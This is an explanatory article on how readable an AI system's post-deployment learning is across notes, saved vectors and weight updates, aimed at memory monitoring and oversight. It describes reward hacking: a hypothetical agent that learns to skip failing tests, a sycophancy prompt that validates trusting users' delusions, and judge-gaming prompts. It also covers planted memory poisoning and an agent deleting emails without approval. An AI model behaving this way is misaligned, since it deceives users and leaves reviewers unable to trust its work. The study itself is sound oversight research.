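# How readable is what a deployed AI system has learned? Text memory, latent state and weight updates compared

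## What a deployed model can learn, and where it is kept

Deployment-time learning is lasting change in an AI system's behaviour caused by what the system encounters after release. Most language models in use stop learning before release and do not change afterwards. Developers and researchers now also build systems that carry something over from one job to the next. A coding assistant may write notes about a company's codebase and read them the next morning, and some experimental systems retrain a small part of the model on the work it has just done. This helps with repeated work, but it also makes the system gradually differ from the one the developer tested, so whoever is responsible for it needs a way to find out what it has learned since.

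How hard it is to read what a deployed system has learned depends on how the system stores it. It can keep what it learns as written notes, as numerical state inside the model, or as changes to the model's weights. Only the notes can be read directly, and even a clear note may have nothing to do with why the system acts as it does.

### How a language model runs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the software represents as numbers. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the computation again. Each run is called a forward pass. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine how a forward pass turns input into output, and training adjusts them. The activations are the intermediate results of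 a forward pass, which are vectors (ordered lists of numbers). Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which processing each new token uses two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token. The software saves these vectors in a KV cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at every step.

The context window is the set of tokens a model can take in at once. It holds the user's request, any instructions or documents, and the model's own output so far. That output often includes a chain of thought (CoT), the text a model writes while working towards an answer. In CoT monitoring, a person or another model checks this text for signs of unwanted behaviour. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a file editor or a web browser. The harness is the software that runs this loop, including its prompts and stored notes. An adapter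 is a small set of added weights that a developer can train without changing the original ones. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

### Three places for a lesson

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's behaviour as π_θ(· | c), the probabilities of its possible next actions given a context c and weights θ. With the architecture fixed, experience can affect later behaviour by changing c, as text memory does, or by changing θ, as a weight update does. Latent state fits this notation less well, because vectors from an earlier computation can enter a forward pass without appearing as words in the context. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes latent memory a separate category, alongside token-level and parametric memory.

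Text memory consists of natural-language notes, instructions or logs in which a system keeps what it has learned, and which the harness puts back into the context. The weights stay frozen. It may seem odd to call this learning, since after a year of it the model is still the same model. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which describes an agent that builds up a library of skills, has a formula that shows why the word fits. The agent is in situation s, with memory M, and may take action a:

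π(a | s, M) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c)

Here c is a stored case, μ is the probability that the system retrieves that case, and p is the frozen model's probability of taking action a when given the case. The sum runs over every case in the memory M. Since p is fixed, the agent changes because M does. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), for example, Mistral Large with an external memory of verdicts and corrections succeeded on single attempts 2.6 times as often as a baseline that retrieved from a fixed collection of documents, and 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks became solvable. *Memento-Skills* reserves the term "deployment-time learning" for systems of this kind. Comparing text memory with vectors and weights requires a wider sense of the term that includes all three.

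Latent state consists of vectors, such as those in the KV cache, that a model computes and carries forward without turning them into words. *MAPLE* (2026), a proposal for an agent memory architecture, notes that this state typically disappears when a session ends. When it does, the system has learned nothing lasting. Latent state becomes a form of learning once the system saves the vectors and loads them again later, or compresses a long history into a few of them for reuse. The model then no longer has to re-read its whole history as tokens, according to *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026).

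A weight update changes the parameters of the model or of an adapter attached to it. In the experiments of Mirtaheri and colleagues, an agent made sixteen parallel attempts at a task, the environment scored them, and a training step then adjusted a LoRA adapter that stayed in place for all later tasks. Lessons stored in the weights take up no room in the context, but each update requires a round of training, and an update that helps with one task can harm another. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* warns that later learning could also overwrite the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because both are stored in the same weights. An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, but it can still change the model's behavior while attached.

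A system can store what it learns in more than one form at once. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested a nine-billion-parameter model on 109 tasks and found that replaying past attempts in the context raised the average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%. Adding weight updates by reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6%. Anyone inspecting such an agent would need to examine both the replayed attempts and the weights. There is disagreement about which form will hold most of what future systems learn.

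### Cases that fall in between

Many text memories hold far more notes than fit in the context window, so the harness has to choose among them. Commonly, a separate model turns each note into a vector, called an embedding, and the harness fetches the notes whose vectors are closest to that of the current query. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, observes that such an index can be used to answer "what's most similar?" but not "what caused what?". This could be called text memory or latent state. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying a memory by where it physically persists, whatever it looks like during a run, which settles most such cases. The notes persist as text, so this is text memory with a hard-to-read index attached. By the same rule, a KV cache saved to disk remains latent state, because only the model that produced it can use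 it.

Stored code is similar to text. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes revisions that the model interprets, such as instructions, from revisions that a computer executes. A programmer can read both, but executable code can change what the agent does without ever being in the model's context.

Test-time training methods are harder to classify. They change a model's state or parameters while it processes an input, for instance by training on one stretch of a long document before predicting the next. *Beyond Perplexity* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this in-sequence adaptation and distinguishes it from deployment-time behavioural learning. In the latter, a user mentions something once, such as a dietary preference, and the system must act on it later, when the original conversation is no longer in the context.

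The surveys disagree on how to classify such methods. Titans compresses long-range information into the weights of a small network and keeps updating them as it processes input. Hu and colleagues classify it as latent memory because the network passes vectors to the rest of the model, while *Memory-Centric Continual Learning* classifies it as parametric memory because its parameters keep changing after deployment. MemoryLLM, which maintains a pool of memory vectors in the model's layers, is latent for Hu and colleagues and parametric in *Toward Efficient Agents*. For an inspector, it probably matters more whether the changed numbers persist after the run. A change to the parameters counts as a weight update only if the system keeps it, since resetting them at the end of the run erases the adaptation.

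### An agent that learns to skip tests

Suppose a software company has a coding agent that submits its changes to human reviewers. An automatic test suite runs on every change, but a programmer or the agent can mark a test as skipped, so that the suite ignores it and reports no failure. The agent cannot get a test to pass, so it marks the test as skipped and submits the work, and the reviewer approves it. After this happens several more times, the agent learns that reviewers never check skipped tests, so skipping a failing test gets work approved.

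The lesson may well be correct about the reviewers, and it does raise the approval rate, but it defeats the purpose of having tests. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means doing well on the measured signal without doing what the signal was supposed to measure. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes a form that comes from memory, in which an agent identifies what correlated with task success or user satisfaction in its past interactions and reuses it as a shortcut.

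*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports an experiment on the same mechanism. The experimenters wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each pairing a history of past actions and feedback with a new request. With the histories in memory, models could follow simple rules that had previously been associated with success, at the expense of what the new request required. Without memory, no model gave an unsafe response. Because the experimenters curated the histories, the result shows that memory can be enough to produce the behaviour, but not how often ordinary work would produce such a history. Mirtaheri and colleagues saw a milder effect on standard benchmark tasks, where agents that replayed their past attempts often skipped inspecting and verifying the current task.

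### Four tests of legibility

Legibility is how far an inspector can tell, from the stored form, what a system has learned and what it will do as a result. The word runs together several abilities that can come apart in practice:

- understandable contents: a person can work out what the stored item means;
- causal role: the item is what drives the behaviour;
- traceable origin: the inspector can find the experience that led to it;
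- reversibility: someone can remove the item and its effect.

When most people call a memory readable, they mean that they can understand its contents. A notes file could contain the skipped-test lesson in plain English. It could also contain the lesson as "mark flaky tests as skipped to keep reviews short", which is just as easy to read but reveals much less.

A note can be readable without affecting what the agent does. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning* divides the path from memory to action into four gates: the store has to preserve the record, the agent has to reach it, the agent has to use it, and the use has to affect the outcome. A note can fail at any of them. Memory faithfulness is the degree to which the content of a stored memory drives the behaviour attributed to it. Weight updates raise the same problem. Song and colleagues gave Qwen3 models of three sizes a single step of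 LoRA training on invented facts. The correct answers became more probable, which counts as learning by the usual measure, but the models never produced the facts in free-form answers. Someone inspecting such an update would find a real change in the weights, even though it had not enabled the model to state the facts.

Tracing the skipped-test lesson to its origin requires finding the approvals that led to it. This may not be possible even when the lesson is stored as text. In Du's example, a user corrects a date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the system may condense the three corrections into one note about the user's preferred format. Unless the system also keeps the original records, nobody can trace the note back to the individual corrections. Lessons stored in weights are harder to trace, because training spreads an experience over many numbers that also serve other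 purposes.

Removing everything a model has learned since deployment is easier than removing one lesson and its effects. Hu and colleagues point out that people can add, remove or replace an adapter without disturbing the model underneath, so a company can always remove an adapter that has learned something unwanted, but it then loses everything else the adapter learned. Deleting one line from a file is far more precise, but it leaves in place any other notes the agent wrote while acting on that line. Du warns that one bad entry can pollute a memory for many steps afterwards.

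For the skipped-test lesson, an inspector would find roughly the following.

| | Line in a notes file | Saved vector | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is there | "Reviewers don't check skipped tests; skip failing ones" | A list of numbers tied to one particular model | Matrices of numbers attached to the model's layers |
| Understandable contents | Yes, if the wording is frank | Not by reading; the inspector needs tools that decode vectors | Not by reading; the inspector has to study the changed model |
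| Causal role | Delete the line, rerun the task, and see whether the skipping stops | Remove or replace the vector and rerun | Detach the adapter and rerun; this tests the adapter as a whole, not the single lesson |
| Traceable origin | Good if the harness keeps dates and source records | Only if the system logged which session produced the vector | Training logs may name a batch of sessions, seldom the decisive approval |
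| Reversibility | Delete the line, then look for later notes that depend on it | Delete the vector and whatever else it encodes | Detach the adapter and lose its other lessons, or retrain it without the bad sessions |

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues on agents that keep learning after release, lists four axes on which a memory design can be more or less interpretable. Storage is the choice between natural language and vector embeddings. Retrieval is whether people can see how the system finds a memory, or whether it relies on an obscure search among embeddings. Modularity is whether memories come in units that someone can detach from the main model. Usage is whether the agent reasons about a retrieved memory in words, or takes it up directly in its activations without mentioning it in the chain of thought.

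Storage mainly affects whether people can understand the contents, and modularity whether they can remove them. Retrieval and usage both affect causal role, since they are the steps between a stored memory and an action. Usage also affects opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation with no human-readable step. None of the axes covers origin, perhaps because Subramani and colleagues proposed them for agents in which the process that writes the memories may itself be hard to interpret. Even if a design did well on all four axes, with plain-text files that anyone can delete and an agent that discusses every note it uses, the company might still be unable to find out which approvals taught its agent to skip tests.

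## How text memory works and what it lets people read

*Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "context engineering" for choosing what a model sees, when, and in what form. Text memory extends this work from one job to the next in a cycle of seven steps: experience, reflection, writing, storage, retrieval, use and revision. Nearly everything that passes between steps is text, so a person can check the cycle at several points, though information can also be lost at each of them.

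### From an experience to a note and back

For the coding agent that learned to skip tests, the experience is the log of one job. It holds the request, the model's reasoning, the commands it ran, the edit that marked a test as skipped, and the reviewer's approval. Such logs get long, so harnesses often shorten them early. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends summarising bulky tool output, such as a test log, before it enters the context. If the summary reads "no failures" and omits the number of skipped tests, no later step can recover that number.

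In the reflection step, a model reads the log and the outcome and proposes a lesson, which is a guess about causes. The reviewer may have approved the change without looking at the skipped test, or may have looked and agreed that the test was broken. One log isn't enough to tell which happened, but the model may still record the lesson as fact.

The agent or the harness then decides whether to keep the lesson and, if so, stores it as a written note. A useful record contains more than the note itself. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, proposes six questions about any stored item: what permits it to influence an action, which users and tasks it applies to, whether anyone can revise it, where it came from, whether its effects can be rolled back, and whether it serves as evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or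 a commitment to act. The second question matters a great deal for the skipped-test note, which could apply to one repository or to every project in the company.

On each pass through the agent's loop, the harness builds a new context from documents, tool output and retrieved notes, so old notes and current information share limited space. Ding and colleagues warn that a months-old summary can override new evidence because it matches the query more strongly. Once a note is in the context, the model reads it like any other text and may follow or ignore it.

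The last step in the cycle is revision. Agents commonly append raw experience until the context is full and then summarise it. Letta, a company that builds agents with memory, criticises this in *Continual Learning in Token Space* (2025) because a summary can drop an important detail without warning. It would rather have agents use idle time to review their notes, resolve contradictions and draw general lessons from particular cases. This would probably improve the notes, but each rewrite also takes them further from the original logs.

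### Memory files in current products

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of a session. The file typically contains a project's conventions and commands, and teams often keep it in version control beside their code. Claude Code can also use skills, which are folders of instructions for particular kinds of task. The model sees a short description of each skill and opens the full text when it needs it. When a session outgrows the context window, Claude Code compacts it by replacing the history with a summary.

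Anthropic offers developers a memory tool that lets the model create, read, edit and delete files in a directory the developer controls. Chat assistants like ChatGPT save short statements about a user, such as "is a vegetarian", which the user can view and delete.

An inspector should first ask who wrote the text. If people wrote all of CLAUDE.md, it shows what they told the agent but not what the agent has concluded since. The skipped-test lesson would appear in files the agent writes itself. An agent that has to call a tool to write a note also leaves a record of the call, which helps trace the note to a session.

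### Agentic context engineering

Repeated rewriting can destroy a memory. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe a case on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated applications such as email and a file system. A model rewrote the whole memory after every task. By step 60 the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory. They call this context collapse.

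The ACE method keeps the memory as a playbook of separate entries and never has a model rewrite the whole memory. Each entry has an identifier, counts of how often it was helpful and how often it was harmful, and a short piece of content such as a strategy, a fact about the domain or a common mistake.

Three roles maintain the playbook, and in the main experiments one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, filled all of them. The generator attempts a task with the playbook in its context and marks the entries that helped or misled it. The reflector extracts lessons from the attempt and its outcome, over several rounds if necessary. The curator turns the lessons into a few new or corrected entries. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, merges these into the playbook. A further step compares entries by their embeddings and removes near-duplicates.

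Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld and on two financial tasks, labelling items in company filings (FiNER) and calculating from them (Formula). The table gives average scores in percent. "Beforehand" means ACE built the playbook on training tasks, and "during the test" means it kept updating the playbook after each test task.

| | AppWorld | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Same model without ACE | 42.4 | 69.1 |
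| Beforehand, with correct answers available | 59.4 | 81.9 |
| Beforehand, without correct answers | 57.2 | 77.1 |
| During the test, without correct answers | 59.5 | 72.9 |

A simpler version with no separate reflector and only one pass over the training tasks still averaged 55.1 on AppWorld, so most of the gain came from keeping an itemised playbook at all. (The 59.5 includes a warm-up on training tasks, without which the score was 56.1.)

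The finance column shows how much ACE depends on feedback. An AppWorld agent gets feedback on whether its code ran, but an agent labelling financial items gets no comparable signal about whether its labels are correct. When ACE learned during the test without access to the correct answers, accuracy on FiNER fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to misleading signals that pollute the playbook.

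ACE makes a memory easier to audit in some respects. Each change concerns an entry with its own identifier, so an inspector can see what a given update added. The counters are less reassuring, because they record what the generator marked as helpful, and an entry advising the agent to skip failing tests would probably score high.

Length also makes text memory harder to read. Zhang and colleagues argue that people benefit from concise generalisations, while language models do better with long, detailed contexts and pick out what is relevant. If so, the memory that works best for the model is tiring for a person to read. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a later method that needed 4.8 times fewer task attempts than ACE to reach higher training accuracy. Its contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, the longest being about the length of a short novel.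 A company could have another model read such a file, but it would then rely on that model's judgement.

### Learning by rewriting the prompt

Prompt optimization applies the same cycle to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any request. GEPA, a widely used method, starts with a simple prompt for an executor, the model that performs the task. The executor answers many training examples, and a reward function scores the answers. A second model, the optimizer, reads the examples, answers and scores, and proposes a revised prompt. The software keeps the prompts that score best and repeats the process. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses the same kind of answers and scores to adjust the model's weights, so both methods can learn from the same flawed reward.

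Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, did exactly this. They built three environments with exploitable reward functions:

- Hinted MMLU uses multiple-choice exam questions. Half of them include a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward goes to answers that follow the hint. Where there is no hint, it goes to the correct answer.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas. Stored memories show that some users accept AI advice uncritically and others check it. Agreeing with the trusting users earns reward.
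- In Word Chain, the model links words through common phrases (ROCK, ROLL, DICE) and then criticises its own chain. A language model grades the result after reading the criticism, so admitting a flaw can cost reward.

They then compared GEPA prompts with RL-trained models that hacked at similar rates, checking whether the prompts described the hacking strategy and whether the RL models' chains of thought mentioned it. In all three environments, prompts that led to frequent hacking described the strategy in a significant majority of cases, while the RL models mentioned it less consistently.

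One prompt from Targeted Sycophancy sorts users into "The Skeptic" and "The Believer" and lists signs of each, such as consulting a doctor or acting on advice without review. It then instructs the executor to debunk the skeptic's suspicion and validate the believer's, so a reader can see the strategy directly. The RL-trained models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they didn't share the user's delusion, but very rarely that they treated trusting and skeptical users differently.

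The comparison somewhat favours prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll chose environments where a model can hack without reasoning about it in words. It also measures whether the description is there, and it would be harder to establish whether a busy reviewer would notice it. Biddulph and Carroll expect that a person could inspect the result carefully, since each run produces a single prompt, but in their experiments a language model found and removed the bad instructions.

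This removal, called sanitization, has no equally direct counterpart in RL. It generally lowered the flawed reward, raised the reward the designers actually wanted, and reduced hacking, while keeping useful advice on how to answer in the prompt.

In a few cases the sanitizing model deleted the main description of the hack but left phrases that still caused some of the hacking. One Hinted MMLU prompt described the executor as a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script. This made the executor more likely to copy answers from hints that took the form of a fake grading script. In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the executor endorse users' beliefs. A reader can understand both phrases but could easily mistake them for matters of style.

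An optimized prompt also leaves out instructions for anything the executor already did. In an early version of Word Chain, the executor often wrote no self-criticism even before optimization, so GEPA did not need to add an instruction to omit it. The absence of an instruction for a behavior is therefore evidence about what the system learned during optimization, but little evidence about habits already in the weights.

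In two of the three environments, no optimized prompt matched the reward that RL achieved. GEPA makes a few large edits, while RL makes many small adjustments, and some strategies may be hard to put into words. Biddulph and Carroll narrowed the gap by showing the optimizer example answers from an RL-trained model, which helped even when they withheld that model's chain of thought. Because the reward was for hacking, the gap doesn't measure how much useful performance a developer would lose by choosing prompt optimization over RL. Developers could also use both methods, first running prompt optimization to find the loopholes in an environment, then closing them before training any weights there.

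### Whether text also limits the harm

A lesson that people can read may still be very bad. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares reward hacking through weights, persistent prompts and selection, which means sampling several answers and returning the one with the highest score. Based on a mathematical framework and a review of published cases, with no new experiments on language models, it concludes that none of the three is always safest. This counts against the argument that text keeps the damage small because a prompt can only draw on what the model can already do, whereas training can change the model itself.

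Let J be the average true reward a system earns, and Ĵ the average score its evaluator gives it. The gap g = Ĵ − J is the amount by which the evaluator overrates the system. Let d be the average KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the system's outputs after optimization and before it. If the evaluator's error on any single output always lies within a range of width M, then

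|g(after) − g(before)| ≤ M · √(d/2)

A system that stays close to its original behaviour therefore can't become much more overrated than it was. When choosing the best of n answers, d has a known limit of log n − (n − 1)/n, but this is often too loose to help. If both rewards are between 0 and 1, M can be as large as 2. Choosing the best of 16 answers then allows the gap to change by up to about 1.9, and it can't change by more than 2 in any case.

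The length of a prompt does not set such a limit. Even if a notes file is restricted to 500 words, a single line in it may change the agent's behaviour drastically. To use the formula for text memory, a developer would have to measure how the agent's behaviour changed.

A larger change in behaviour is also not necessarily worse. Wahi calculates an example with five possible answers and an average true reward of 0.31 at their original probabilities. One evaluator overrates two poor answers that are rare at first, and another overrates a poor answer that the system already gives half the time. Wahi uses two simple formulas in place of real training and real prompts. The first can shift probability freely among the answers, and the second can shift it only in a fixed direction and by a limited amount. The table shows how the true reward changes as each formula is used to raise the evaluator's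 score.

| Method | Evaluator overrates rare answers | Evaluator overrates a common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Free shifting (for weights) | Rises to 0.67, ends at 0.40 | Falls below 0.31 |
| Selection | Rises to 0.68, then approaches 0.10 | Falls below 0.31 |
| Limited shifting (for prompts) | Ends at 0.60 | Ends at 0.04 |

With the first evaluator, the limited method does best because it can't concentrate on the rare bad answers. With the second, the bad answer is easy to reach, so the limit gives no protection. The example proves only that this can happen. But any coding model can mark a test as skipped in one line, so that exploit resembles the second case, and a short note would probably be enough to teach it. Text may offer more protection against an exploit that takes a long and unfamiliar series of steps.

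If training can produce every behaviour that prompts can, then the worst behaviour it can produce is at least as bad, and in this sense changing the weights is always at least as dangerous as prompting. But that doesn't determine which exploit a given method will find. In one study that Wahi cites, RL was better at discovering loopholes than methods that left the weights unchanged, with a 25-fold gap in an example about social-media engagement. Wahi cautions against treating that figure as a general multiplier.

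Wahi also reports a case from a production system in which the hacking happened entirely in text. An automatic revision to a prompt raised the share of answers whose reasoning an AI judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had the system imitate wording the judge tended to accept, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. Anyone could read the new prompt, but a reader would have to know which wording the judge tended to accept to recognise the exploit. The prompt would also affect every later answer because it persisted, whereas a bad choice made by selection affects only one.

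### Inspecting and correcting stored text

In another incident that Wahi describes, incorrect labels led the optimization process to remove correct compliance rules from a prompt. A reviewer who read only the new prompt would see nothing wrong, because the problem was the missing rules. Comparing it with the previous version would show the deletions. The tools programmers have used for decades to compare versions of text files also work on an agent's notes. Letta lists the operations that text memory permits: saving a checkpoint, comparing versions, rolling back, deleting, and branching, which means keeping two versions side by side.

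Version history also helps trace a lesson to its origin by showing when a line appeared, but it doesn't necessarily show why. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) started GEPA from a defective prompt on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. They describe the sequence of revisions as uninterpretable, even though every prompt in it was ordinary text. An inspector would have more evidence about why each change was made if the harness stored the optimizer's reasons and the examples it had seen with each version.

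A company worried about its agents skipping tests can search all their notes for "skip" in seconds. That search would miss a note worded as "set aside unreliable checks", so a model would also have to read the notes for meaning. The company can look for the lesson in both ways before an agent next encounters a failing test. Biddulph and Carroll point out that chain-of-thought monitoring can't be used to look for lessons in advance, because a monitor sees the reasoning only for tasks that arise.

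Filters have to cover what the system retains as well as what it is currently reading. Ding and colleagues describe poisoned memories that an attacker plants during an ordinary interaction and that take effect long after the attacker's session has ended. A later user's request may be harmless, so a filter that checks only the request will miss the poisoned memory. A filter on the memory store can block the memory when the agent tries to write it, or find it in a later sweep.

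When an inspector finds a bad note, deleting it is usually a better remedy than adding a rule against it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzle games with planted loopholes. Explicitly forbidding hacking lowered the hacking rate in every model, but some hacking remained. Removing text had a stronger effect in *Countdown-Code* (2026), which trained two Qwen models with an extra sentence in the prompt that encouraged them to exploit a loophole. The models did so nearly 100% of the time during training, and almost never once the sentence was removed. The tasks differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Deletion worked even though the Qwen models had also learned the hack in their weights, because the behaviour still depended on the sentence.

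Even so, Ding and colleagues note that information from a deleted record can remain in summaries derived from it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that readable entries would let a company remove particular items for privacy or legal reasons, but the company would also have to find every entry that repeats the information.

Rolling back avoids the search by restoring the whole memory to an earlier date, but it also removes every useful note written since. This is simple with text files, yet Ding and colleagues call it the rarest capability in the life cycle of agent memory, because most of the work they surveyed concerns storing and retrieving information. Rollback also doesn't undo the agent's past actions. If the software company restored last month's notes, its agent would no longer read the advice to skip failing tests, but the tests it had already skipped would stay off until someone turned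 them back on.

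## When text memory does not show what shapes behaviour

Deleting a bad note fixes an agent's behaviour only if the note was causing it. The agent may be ignoring the note. An earlier summary may have dropped the condition that made the note true, or several notes that are harmless on their own may cause harm together. The agent may also use words in ways that outsiders don't understand. Researchers have measured ignored notes and lossy summaries in some detail, but they have much less evidence on harmful combinations of notes and private uses of words.

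*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the sequence by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, reports Ben Rank and Maksym Andriushchenko's argument that memory faithfulness and memory monitoring will probably become research agendas in their own right. In memory monitoring, a person or a model checks the stored memory for signs of unwanted behaviour. The post predicts that this will complement checks on an agent's reasoning and actions, because the monitor gets an overview of everything the agent has retained. But monitoring depends on faithfulness, because a monitor will raise false alarms if it reads notes the agent ignores and miss real problems if it reads notes stripped of their conditions.

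### Notes the agent ignores

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured faithfulness by altering an agent's stored experience and rerunning the task. If the agent's behaviour doesn't change, the altered content wasn't driving it. The study tested 13 models on nine benchmarks, using four published text-memory frameworks. The stored experience was either raw (full logs of earlier successful attempts) or condensed into short lessons.

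They altered the logs by emptying them (leaving the heading in place), shuffling the steps, or substituting logs from unrelated tasks. They altered the lessons by emptying them, corrupting words at random, or replacing them with strings of symbols or irrelevant statements such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion".

Changing the logs usually hurt performance a lot, while changing the lessons usually made little difference. The table gives some results for a framework in which several agents share one memory, tested on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks.

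| Model | Change to the memory | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | None | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | Logs supplied in advance replaced with irrelevant ones | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | Agents' own logs emptied | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | Lessons replaced with symbols | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Steps in the agents' own logs shuffled | 47.0% |

With all the lessons replaced by symbols, the Qwen agents completed only one fewer of ALFWorld's 134 tasks. Chance could easily move these scores by 5 points, so the 6.8-point drop from emptying the logs is weak evidence, but chance can't explain drops of around 30 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also insensitive to the lessons on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. It scored 53 with the original lessons and between 47 and 56 with altered ones.

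To check whether the logs had simply drowned out the lessons, Zhao and colleagues tested ReasoningBank, a framework that stores only lessons, on tasks in simulated websites. Removing the lessons section lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on all four groups of tasks. But when they kept the section and filled it with corrupted text, irrelevant statements or symbols, the success rate barely fell and sometimes rose slightly. Some of the benefit apparently came from having a block of text there at all. So if deleting a suspicious note changes a system's behaviour, that doesn't prove the note's meaning was responsible. Replacing the note with a neutral one of the same length and format is a safer test.

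Many of the lessons were vague, which may partly explain the insensitivity. One from ExpeL, another of the frameworks, recommends refining a search query when the results are unrelated, which a capable model would do anyway. On some tasks the model may not need any stored experience. When Qwen3-32B answered two further sets of multi-step questions, altering either the logs or the lessons changed accuracy by at most five points. Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced the output of Qwen3 models. The lessons had little influence at any layer, while the log of the current task dominated the later layers.

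Despite these results, the company with the test-skipping agent still has reason to read its agent's notes. The skipped-test lesson names a specific action, unlike most of the lessons in these experiments. The experiments also mostly measured success rates, which don't show how an agent succeeded. If a benchmark counted a job as done whether the agent repaired a test or skipped it, a note could affect which one it did without changing the score.

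Zhao and colleagues also examined tasks that an agent completed without stored lessons but failed with them. In one, a customer asked how much refund to expect for a cancelled order. A stored lesson discouraged opening an order's details when the total was already visible. The agent cited this lesson in its reasoning and reported $2,126.32 from the list of orders. Without the lessons, it opened the right order and correctly reported $365.42. A reviewer would probably have approved that lesson as a harmless way to save time.

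With the two Qwen3 models they examined, 61% to 87% of such failures on each group of tasks happened because the lessons distracted the agent from its goal. These lessons affected behaviour, but not in the way a reader would expect from their wording.

A person can check short lessons much faster than full logs, but the logs had far more influence on what the agents did, so an inspector who reads only the lessons is likely to miss the more important part of the memory. A follow-up by an overlapping group, *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (2026), has the agent consult its stored experience while reasoning, and only when needed. This is meant to improve performance, but the calls could also give inspectors a record of when the agent consulted its memory.

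### What summaries leave out

Suppose the coding agent first writes "Skip the payment tests while the test server is down, then turn them back on". A later rewrite shortens this to "Skip the payment tests". Both versions are easy to read, but the second is bad advice whenever the server is working. An inspector who sees only the second version cannot tell that there was ever a condition.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied this kind of damage with ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. They then had it write lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles, updating its memory after each one. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 solved 52.6% of the puzzles. When each update covered all the solutions together, accuracy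 stayed at 100%.

One cause was that rewriting a lesson removed the conditions under which it applied. In ALFWorld, placing an object and cleaning it before placing it are separate types of task, and overgeneralised lessons misled the agent when it moved between them. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of simple science experiments, Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared a memory that accumulated lessons over 15 tasks with memories written afresh for each task. The accumulated memory gained overgeneralised entries about five times as fast as the fresh memories, as judged by a model.

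They also tested which part of the updating process did the damage, by restricting what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its memory.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the existing ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add or delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the existing ones | 70.0% |
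| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that forbidding rewrites recovered only 6.8 of the 33.4 points between the worst and best results, and that hiding the existing lessons recovered another 20. These figures don't clearly support their claim that rewriting is the most damaging single step. A mistaken early lesson seems to do much of its harm by influencing later lessons. An error that an inspector finds in today's notes may therefore come from a line the agent has since deleted.

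Compaction causes similar losses within a single long job. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that summaries tend to lose exact values, edge cases and exceptions to general rules first. A rule is often safe to follow only if its exceptions are known. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) adds that the length and content of summaries become less stable as the context grows, so an inspector can't predict what a given summary will omit.

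*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested how well compaction preserves side constraints, which are instructions about how an agent should carry out a task. In its example, compaction drops the user's constraint and describes the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user then asks the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without approval. In a test with naturally occurring constraints and coding-agent logs, no method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an average of 17% across the whole test suite.

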